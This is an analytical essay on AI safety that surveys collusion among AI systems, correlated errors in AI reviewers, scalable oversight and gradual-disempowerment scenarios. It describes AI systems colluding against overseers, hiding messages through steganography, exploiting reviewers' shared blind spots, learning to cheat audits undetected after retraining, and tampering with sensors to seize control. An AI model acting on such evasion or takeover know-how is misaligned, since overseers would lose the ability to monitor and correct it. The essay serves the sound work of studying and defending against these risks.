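Drexler argues that a sensible developer would want most of the right-hand column anyway. Someone who needs a reliable answer will ask several different systems and have critics check the answers, and one critic is enough to expose a bad answer. Someone who wants consistent results will use a fixed model that starts each problem with no memory of the last, so it can't build up trust with an accomplice or return a favour. It also makes sense to give each system only the information its task requires, which leaves a would-be conspirator guessing about who else is involved and what they want.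 Drexler thinks even an entirely selfish superintelligent system would find collusion a losing strategy in these conditions.

Suppose a conspiracy fails if any system reports it, and each system independently has a 10% chance of doing so. With 20 systems, the conspiracy survives 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and with 50, about 0.5% of the time. But if the 20 systems are copies of one model facing the same choice, they may all decide alike, in which case the conspiracy survives 90% of the time.

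Drexler accepts that copies are a special case, and that for some purposes people should treat any number of them as a single source of information. He has suggested precautions that would work even on copies. One is to deny them a shared clock, which would make it hard for them to coordinate the timing of their actions. Another is for auditors to restart a system from a saved state many times, with different inputs, so that it could never be confident that a chance to deceive was real.

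*How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes critics who expect a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody can build one. Many complex jobs don't divide cleanly into parts. It is also hard to choose how capable each service should be, since powerful services are harder to make safe individually and weak ones are harder to combine into something competitive.

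The industry has mostly developed as the critics expected. Companies build general models and run teams of copies that communicate freely, which puts them in the left-hand column on several counts. Drexler was answering the claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, and one workable design is enough to defeat that claim, so the industry's choices don't refute him. Developers might still be unwilling to pay for such a design, and the record so far isn't encouraging.

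### A bargain that leaves people out

Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently capable systems would find a way to cooperate whatever roles people gave them. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and says the natural outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other and not with humanity. In his example, one AI has a hidden goal of making paperclips, and its job is to check the designs of another whose hidden goal is making staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gains by approving the design.

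*Irretrievability* puts this in terms of Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient for a group if no member can do better without another doing worse. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to negotiate an outcome close to this among themselves. He thinks it would not spare the Earth and its sunlight, because the systems could all do better by using both.

Suppose people and two AI systems, A and B, share 100 units of resources. If both systems serve people honestly, people keep 90 units and each system gets 5 for its own purposes. If both collude, each takes 50 and people get nothing. If only one tries to collude, the other reports it and gets a reward of 15, while people shut down the offender. The table gives A's units first, then B's.

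| | B is honest | B colludes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 5, 5 | 15, 0 |
| **A colludes** | 0, 15 | 50, 50 |

Honest service is Pareto-efficient if we count people as well as AI systems A and B, because any extra unit for either system has to come from people. It is inefficient only if we count A and B alone. So people lose because they aren't party to the deal, rather than because the deal is more efficient.

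The example has two stable outcomes, one in which A and B are both honest and one in which they both collude. A does best by doing whatever it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B colluding. Colluding is worth 50p to A, and honesty is worth 15p + 5(1 − p), so A does better by colluding whenever p is above 12.5%. Collusion therefore requires very little trust, which favours Yudkowsky's position.

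But people choose some of these numbers. If they offered 60 units for a report instead of 15, a system would gain more by reporting whatever the other system did, and people would still keep 40. The reward needed falls as the number of systems grows. Twenty conspirators sharing everything equally would get only 5 units each, so each would gain more from a reward of 6 for being the first to report. This supports Drexler's view that having more systems helps, though the systems have to believe that people would deliver the reward. Doubt about whether the plot would work also makes reporting more attractive. With the original reward of 15, a system that was sure its partner would join the plot would still report if it thought the plot had less than a 30% chance of working.

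Yudkowsky would reply that a bigger reward deters only systems that can't make binding commitments. With a reward of 60, A and B face the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each could prove to the other that it would collude if and only if its partner did, neither could betray a colluding partner, and they could take 50 units each. He thinks that superintelligent systems could do this by reasoning about each other's code, and that people couldn't join in because they can't reason reliably about such code.

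The example also assumes that neither system cares what happens to people. A system that valued each unit people keep more than half as much as a unit of its own would prefer honest service to collusion. Collusion could therefore fail if even one of the systems it depends on were partially aligned, though in this example the alignment would have to be substantial.

### Whether the systems could trust each other

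A and B still need a reason to believe that their deal would hold once people were gone. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* describes the usual suggestions. One is that good reasoning leads different thinkers to similar methods, so each system could predict the other by looking at itself, and they could agree without communicating. Another is that they could inspect each other's code and jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. If they needed to communicate under supervision, they might use steganography, hiding messages in ordinary text or slightly odd programming choices.

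These suggestions would be hard for the systems to carry out. Two excellent reasoners may use the same methods and still want different things, and each has to know that the other's choice depends on the same reasoning as its own. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so systems that inspect each other's code would need a way of verifying goals that human researchers have not found. Before handing over everything to a joint successor, A and B would also have to stop each other from sabotaging it. The essay acknowledges this last problem, and replies that people sometimes make treaties and superintelligent systems should be better at it.

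So a system could well be able to overpower people but unable to verify what another system wants. Drexler's precautions would work while that was the case, but nobody knows how long such a period would last, or whether it would come at all.

But a deal might not need enforcement. Suppose A and B expect to fight over the 100 units after defeating people, and each has an even chance of winning. On average, each would get 50 units, the same as from an agreed split, minus whatever the fight destroys. So two equally matched systems could reasonably join forces without trusting each other. If B had only a 10% chance of winning, however, colluding would be worth 10 units to it on average, and it would do better to report A for 15. People looking for an informer would probably do best to start with the weaker systems.

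*A Common Sense Argument* mainly argues that powerful groups that hate each other often unite to exploit weaker ones, because they can talk to each other faster and better than the weak can talk to them. This argument needs no exotic decision theory. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. While the tribe waits for its next meeting, the two powers meet many times, notice what it is doing and agree on terms that suit them both. One reader objected in the comments that the history is wrong, because colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other while local peoples took sides. Someone replied by asking how often those peoples ended up better off for it.

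Rivalry between AI systems seems to protect people only if the rivals need them for something, or at least avoid harming them while they fight. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges treats a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between AI systems as an existential risk of its own, and argues that aligning each system with its owner wouldn't remove it. Systems that serve their owners faithfully could still go to war if those owners were hostile to each other.

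A balance between rival systems might not last. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues argue that people benefit from cooperating because each has skills the others lack and nobody can learn everything. AI systems that keep improving at different speeds would lose that reason to cooperate, since the fastest could acquire any skill the others had. O'Connell and colleagues therefore expect a single system to dominate. Yudkowsky predicts nearly the opposite, that the systems would agree on a fair division, although people lose in both cases. The argument for a single dominant system assumes that intelligence can grow without practical limit and that nobody reacts in time. If a lead took years to build, the systems falling behind would have good reason to side with people against the leader.

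Drexler and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2022, and the exchange narrowed their disagreement. Yudkowsky said he could believe that people might keep fairly weak general systems from cooperating, but he asked how anyone could use those systems to stop somebody else from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using them to plan, test and build defences in advance, so that any scheming by stronger systems would have limited effect. Yudkowsky thought it safer, though still not safe, to build one system that thought only about a single engineering problem. Systems meant to catch each other lying have to think about minds and deception, the subjects he most wanted a dangerous system to avoid.

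Much of this depends on timing. Drexler's argument requires that systems be able to design strong defences before they can make secret bargains, and that people put those defences in place during that period.

### Ten reviewers and one blind spot

Preventing collusion would not be enough if the systems all made the same mistakes. Suppose ten AI reviewers check every action an agent proposes, and each misses 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss a given harmful action is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

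Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from one blind spot that they all share. One harmful action in ten falls into the blind spot, and nobody catches it. For the other nine in ten, each reviewer must miss at a rate q that keeps its overall rate at 20%:

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9.

The chance that all n reviewers miss is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
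|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

With ten reviewers, the blind spot makes it about a million times more likely that all of them miss a harmful action than if their misses were independent. Adding a second reviewer provides nearly all the benefit, and a thousand more would not bring the chance of a complete miss below 10%. Even if the blind spot accounted for only 1% of each reviewer's misses, all ten would still miss one harmful action in 500, roughly 20,000 times the independent rate.

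These figures apply to harmful actions that occur regardless of who is watching. A capable system that wanted to cause harm would look for the reviewers' blind spot and act only there, so their average record would be almost useless for estimating their chance of catching it.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of ten reviewers can block an action alone and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they will block about 40% of harmless actions. Developers would be tempted to require two or three objections before blocking an action, which would remove some of the protection Drexler expects from a single honest critic.

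### How similar the errors of different models are

The size of the shared blind spot can partly be measured. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 349 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Each leaderboard's data covered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. To avoid counting two models as similar merely because both were good, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer.

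On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both missed a question would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they picked at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

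Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is a problem for oversight, because developers would naturally choose the most accurate models as reviewers.

Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and good models may choose the same nearly correct answers for the same reason good students do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. Their measure also doesn't show how often two models both get a question wrong, which the calculation about ten reviewers requires.

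They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. The comparison overstates the problem, because some applicants were poor fits and accurate firms would agree about them too. Far more applicants got no interviews when every firm used the same model than when firms used different ones, even if those all came from one company.

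Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more refined measure. Its basic form compares how often two models actually agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. Two of the reviewers in the earlier example would agree 82% of the time, compared with 68% by chance, which gives a score of 0.44. Goel and colleagues' measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

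Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and every judge still favoured similar models after accounting for the accuracy of the model being judged. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

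Both studies used models that are now well out of date. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) extends the finding to different kinds of judge by comparing ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at scoring work against written criteria. Both kinds tended to depart from human scores in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more effort and instructions aimed at a known weakness of that decision model. A decision model from a second company showed much the same pattern, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The study can't separate the possible causes. The errors might come from shared training, but they might also come from unwritten conventions or disagreements among the human raters, in which case some of the "errors"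 would partly reflect the human scores.

None of these experiments involved a system trying to get something harmful past its reviewers, but their results make it unsafe to assume that reviewers fail independently. A developer who wants to rely on several reviewers has to measure how often they fail together, because reviewers bought from different companies may still do so.

### Weaker systems judging stronger ones

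The reviewers may also be less capable than the system they review, particularly if developers trust only their older models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to underrate models more accurate than itself, because it can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. It also overrates weaker models, whose mistakes it often shares.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They treated oversight as a contest between the two and rated models with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. They tested four contests: the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies; a debate in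 front of a judge; a search for a backdoor hidden in computer code; and a wargame.

They then used the results to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one and, if that model passes, it becomes the trusted checker of the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for backdoors and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates fall for larger gaps.

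Those are poor odds for preventing a disaster, but they depend heavily on the task, and debate did about five times as well as the search for backdoors. A real overseer might also have advantages that these games leave out, such as running the stronger system thousands of times or looking at its internal workings. The games can't show how a superintelligence would behave, but they do suggest that developers should work out which kinds of oversight still work when the overseer is much weaker than the system before depending on any of them.

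Differences between models can also help here. Goel and colleagues studied stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more when the two were less alike, apparently because each had knowledge the other lacked. A weak supervisor with different strengths may therefore be more useful than a slightly better one that closely resembles its student.

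### Networks of agents

Unlike Drexler's arrangement, an open economy of agents has no designer who decides which systems communicate with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the possible failures of such an economy by the agents' aims. In miscoordination, agents have compatible aims but fail to act together, as when two self-driving cars both give way and block a junction. In conflict, agents with different aims harm each other or bystanders in pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to, as when pricing agents that should compete keep prices high.

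The report then lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. Agents may know different things, which lets them bluff and deceive one another. The pattern of connections between them may let an error or a malicious instruction spread widely. Competition may select for agents with traits nobody would have chosen. Feedback between agents may push a market or a network out of control within seconds. Agents may be unable to make promises that others believe. A group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. Having many agents also creates new security problems, since an attacker can divide a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless.

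Some measures that reduce the risk of conflict between AI systems increase the risk of collusion, and vice versa. Agents that can make credible promises are less likely to fight but better able to collude, as A and B were once they could prove their commitments. Cutting off communication between systems makes it harder for them to conspire, but it also makes accidental conflict more likely. Preventing systems from cooperating against people is therefore a narrower task than setting them against each other, and it requires more care.

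Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents rather than in a single model. Agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent, might together do almost anything a person can. Tests of individual agents could then miss the moment when the network became dangerous.

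One proposal is to keep AI agents inside "sandbox economies", where they trade under rules that people design. These economies might be completely closed, or they might allow approved transactions with the outside world. Market rules would make harmful behaviour unprofitable, records would let auditors trace who did what, and agents would earn reputations that affect who deals with them. People would oversee both the individual agents and the system as a whole.

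This applies several of Drexler's conditions to an economy. Limited channels and good records would make secret agreements harder, and a boundary would give people a place to stop a failure before it spread. Reputation looks like the weakest part, because an agent could earn a good one the way the patient thief does in Yudkowsky's loan example. If a million agents run on the same weights, their million good records may be evidence about only one model. An agent with a bad record could also come back under a new name unless the market ties identities to owners or models.

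The sandbox must withstand commercial pressure as well as be technically secure. Audits and approvals take time, and a firm whose agents trade outside the sandbox could be faster and have lower costs than its rivals inside. Unless the rules bind everyone, competition will tend to draw the most capable agents out of the sandboxed market.

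## Scenarios in which people hand over control gradually

People could lose control through commercial pressure like this even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. A firm that lets its agents act without waiting for approval may beat a rival that makes them wait, and each manager who hands over another decision may have a good reason to. Three well-known scenarios describe how many such handovers could add up to an irreversible loss of control. They are stories and arguments rather than forecasts, so the important questions are whether their mechanisms are realistic and when people would lose the ability to interrupt them.

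### Getting what people can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper is easier to measure than giving them real control over resources.

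People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens this gap because developers can use it to search enormous numbers of strategies for the highest-scoring one. At first, a higher score usually means a better result. A police force that reduces complaints, for example, has probably improved. But the strategies with the best scores may include hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors may see their accounts grow while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having the effect they wanted.

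For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects choosing measures to become too complex for human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems also pursue something easy to measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Thoughtful people disagree about whether things are going well, since many people really are getting richer. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

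Fixing failures by trial and error depends on somebody noticing them. In these scenarios, trial and error makes AI systems better at raising the measured score, but it doesn't improve anything the score leaves out.

### How patching visible faults can hide deeper ones

In 2021 Christiano turned this idea into a longer story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. (Outer alignment means rewarding a system in training for what people really want.) In the story, AI systems run factories and warehouses, write code, invest money and help the US military buy and control drones. People understand most of this at first. As changes come faster, people can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results, such as whether the products sell and whether American cities stay safe in war games.

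The early failures are easy to recognise. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report output that brings in no revenue. Drones in a war game let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise advisers for frauds that are discovered later, correct the audited figures, and use satellites to check on the city. Then they audit the auditors and install so many cameras that corrupting any one camera achieves nothing.

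Each fix works, but it rewards two kinds of behaviour equally. If training penalises a system whenever people find a fraud, the system can avoid the penalty by being honest or by committing only frauds that people won't find. Which of these the system learns depends on which is easier to learn.

Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, each running a factory. Ninety do their job properly. The other ten fake their results, and the auditors catch five of them. The company retrains those five. Three become honest, and two learn to cheat without being caught. The fault rate in the audits falls from 5% to zero, while the number of systems cheating undetected rises from five to seven. The company is better off, with 93 honest systems instead of 90, but it has lost its only evidence that anything is still wrong. Developers have already seen this on a small scale, in models that kept misbehaving after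 a penalty but stopped producing outputs the monitor would flag.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some checks out of training. Suppose one training run in five produces an honest system, and a check that the developer never trains against catches 90% of the dishonest ones. If the developer discards every system that fails and starts again, about 71% of those that pass will be honest (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)), compared with 20% without the check. This depends on the check still catching 90% of dishonest systems as they become more capable, and on the developer being willing to throw away expensive training runs.

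In Christiano's story, people run out of independent checks. AI systems build the sensors and maintain the communications between them. Watchdog systems trained to raise alarms can always find something frightening to report, and people can no longer tell real dangers from bogus ones. An ordinary AI auditor finds no problem, while a more suspicious one always finds a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand.

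Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows it. AI systems tamper with sensors, seize data centres and replace the incoming data with false readings that always look good. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Repair has failed well before that. Earlier in the story, people still understand enough to shut everything down while experts investigate, but no country will do it alone for fear of becoming militarily irrelevant. Later, the danger is great enough to justify acting together, but people can't recognise it. Their last real chance comes while they can still tell true warnings from false ones without relying on an AI system trained to keep trouble out of the reports.

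Christiano presents this as an unlikely combination, in which alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects. He places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of the three. As a thought experiment, it shows that a long run of successful patches can still end in disaster, but not how often that would happen. The main events take about three years, and Christiano thinks the story would be significantly less frightening if change were much slower.

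### When many systems fail together

*What failure looks like* also considers AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well, because systems that do so get deployed and trusted. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes this outcome more likely. But training changes systems a little at a time, so it may produce one that does roughly the right thing before it produces one clever enough to benefit from pretending to.

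Testing AI systems for influence-seeking can backfire. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Once AI systems can outthink people, people need other AI systems to catch the ones that seek influence, and the systems doing the catching may seek it too.

Early on, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful, but occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police force might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People deal with these incidents. But if they stop every small failure quickly, they may never get a warning shot, a serious but survivable incident that shows the larger danger clearly enough to make them pay for a real solution.

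Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some automated systems fail because conditions are unlike those they were trained in. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which puts more systems in unfamiliar conditions. Systems that behaved well only to gain influence now have more to gain by competing for power after the collapse. Accidental and deliberate failures happen together, and people may be unable to tell them apart.

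In this scenario, people may lose the ability to recover from such a failure long before one happens. By then they depend on automated systems for both essential supplies and emergency response, so after a failure they could neither trust the systems nor manage without them. People may not notice that they have lost this ability, because the systems still work.

Human control could also end quietly. A general might give an order that the automated army ignores, and when the government tries to respond through its other institutions, they ignore it too. Some readers took Christiano to mean that people would merely become irrelevant, but a commenter under the essay objected that AI systems in these scenarios also end up with military power and could take what people have by force.

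In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that going back would be difficult once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way of getting the work done, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose a return to the old arrangement. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano also agrees that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment.

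### Companies that trade mainly with one another

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thinks competition could do most of the damage even if each AI system served its owners fairly well. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web". ("Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors rather than one.) It goes roughly like this:

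1. Companies buy AI management software that soon runs their staff better than managers do. Firms that refuse it fall behind.
2. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, because they make deals faster than firms that rely on people.
3. Software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
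4. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they relied on to follow the money.
5. People get plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that the firms are harming consumers.
6. People eventually agree that the firms are working against humanity's long-term survival. But the factories are now well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
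7. Production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details, but the story ends the same way each time. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks also automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom until stricter countries give way or fall behind.

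Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it reaches the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's mind about dinner may even be easier than stopping one person from going.

Fixing individual systems doesn't work in this story because if a government closes or retrains one company, a competitor takes over its business. Governments can close the whole web of companies, but only until too many people rely on it to live. In the version with automated banks, they could close it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

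The benefits also weaken opposition. In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and most people are delighted.

Christiano, whose own story is similar, didn't see why the owners would do so badly. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would tell the board that the company was heading for disaster. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to check in less often, because consulting the board slowed the company down. Every board would want the other companies to slow down too, but none could arrange it. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment, so the two were partly using "misalignment" differently. Critch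 later agreed with a summary according to which the two stories need both poor alignment and poor coordination, and would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either problem.

They still disagreed about how much looking after people would cost a company or country in the race. Suppose the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income its owners reinvest. If everyone else reinvests 99% and a small group reinvests a fraction s, then once the economy has grown by a factor of G, the group's share of the world's wealth is G^(s/0.99 − 1) times what it was. The table uses G = 10,000.

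| Share of income the group spends on people | Fraction of its original share of wealth it still has |
|---|---|
| 2% | 91% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano estimated that the group's share would fall by about half in the 5% case, while this formula gives about a third. On either estimate, competition would hardly hurt a group that spends a few per cent of its income on people, but it would ruin one that spends half.

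The share of world output needed to support people depends on when they ask for it and what they want. Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that just feeding everyone costs about 1% of today's output. Someone who replied to him called that a low bar, and thought that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take closer to all of it. That share would shrink as the economy grew, so the danger would be greatest early on, while people were still expensive to support and companies were already racing to automate.

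### Institutions that no longer need people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to society as a whole. Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is that these institutions have always needed people to function. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them function without people.

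In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI systems do the work, companies no longer have a reason to pay people.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police can refuse. States that get most of their revenue from oil already depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI systems as its police would need its citizens even less.

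Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to disappear when their communities failed. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to one another wouldn't face that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduced it so easily.

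People could gradually lose control even if no AI system were hostile and each one did exactly what its user asked. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say in how the economy uses its resources. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

The early signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. While some tasks still need people, human work becomes more valuable because machines do everything else cheaply. When too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone, pay falls. A government that watched only average wages would see them rise until shortly before the collapse.

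### How one loss weakens correction elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people might rely on to correct problems in society, such as governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments, can also carry harmful influence. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and the profits would pay for more lobbying.

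Correcting the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now live on its payments. They can't threaten it with a strike or a tax revolt, so they depend on its goodwill when it has less reason to care about them. If they ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help, but it would also increase the rewards for manipulating them.

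*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part of the process as a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable and spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. Much of the risk management would have to come late in this chain, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, help at that stage could feed people but leave them dependent on whoever provides it.

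Kulveit and colleagues don't say exactly when repair would fail, and they list finding such tipping points as an open research question. Their argument implies that, roughly, repair fails when no important institution depends on people enough for their refusal to cooperate to matter. People who lose influence in one part of society can win it back if they have enough left in another. For example, workers with votes can elect a government that protects them, and people who can't vote can strike.

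### Owners, voters and honest advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose power, because somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners, who can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that.

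If wages disappeared in the United States, about 60% of national income would move from workers to owners, but the owners would still be people. Davidson therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated rather than everyone to lose it. He can imagine all humans losing power even if developers solve alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

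Kulveit answered that legal ownership can become a formality. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, yet the monarch no longer has any real say over the money. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and losing your savings is much worse if you can't go back to work. Wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

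Another participant in that discussion pointed out that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. If AI systems had to use or threaten force against the legal owners, the scenario would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

Greenblatt argues that honest AI advisers would prevent most of this gradual loss of control. If developers can make AI systems that faithfully serve one person, powerful people will ask these systems whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. Wanting to keep their own power is reason enough to do this, even if they don't care about humanity. Kulveit doubts that the most important AI systems would serve individuals, because companies and ministries would build them to serve the institution, and even an institution's leader often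 serves it more than directs it. An AI system built to serve an institution might tell a citizen that avoiding disempowerment required drastic reform of the government, then refuse to help with that reform because doing so would be illegal.

People would also have to act on the warning. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades without doing enough about it. Davidson thinks coordination on AI would be easier, since only a few countries and companies lead the field, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their leaders would personally lose everything if AI took over. His critics reply that those leaders would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might also knowingly accept an AI takeover in a hundred years if they stayed rich and powerful until then.

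A thought experiment from the same debate shows where the two sides disagree. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument expects Group A to win and its people to lose control.

Greenblatt thinks the result depends on alignment. If B's AI is aligned, it can seek power just as A's does and let people decide later how to use it, so B has nearly an even chance of winning. If nobody has solved alignment, B might spend a month working on it, with a 50% chance of success. Suppose B was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. After the month's delay, B would still lead only if it had started more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. Combined with the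 50% chance of solving alignment, this gives B a one-in-six chance of winning with its people in charge.

Greenblatt regards that delay as happening only once, while the other side expects it to recur with each new generation of AI. Two delays on the same terms would reduce the chance from one in six to one in 36, so the number of delays matters more than the exact length of each.

Davidson's case against total disempowerment seems strong if AI systems serve the people who own them. But if only a few owners and officials kept control, nobody could force them to correct a failure that harmed the rest of humanity, even though they would be able to.

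### Whether slow change leaves time to react

Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. A sudden takeover may leave no time to respond, whereas people could study a gradual one as it happened, with help from AI systems. He doubts that AI could stay only moderately misaligned for long. Companies would have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they should steadily improve alignment. If they secretly sabotaged the work, people would face the more familiar danger of AI systems that seek power.

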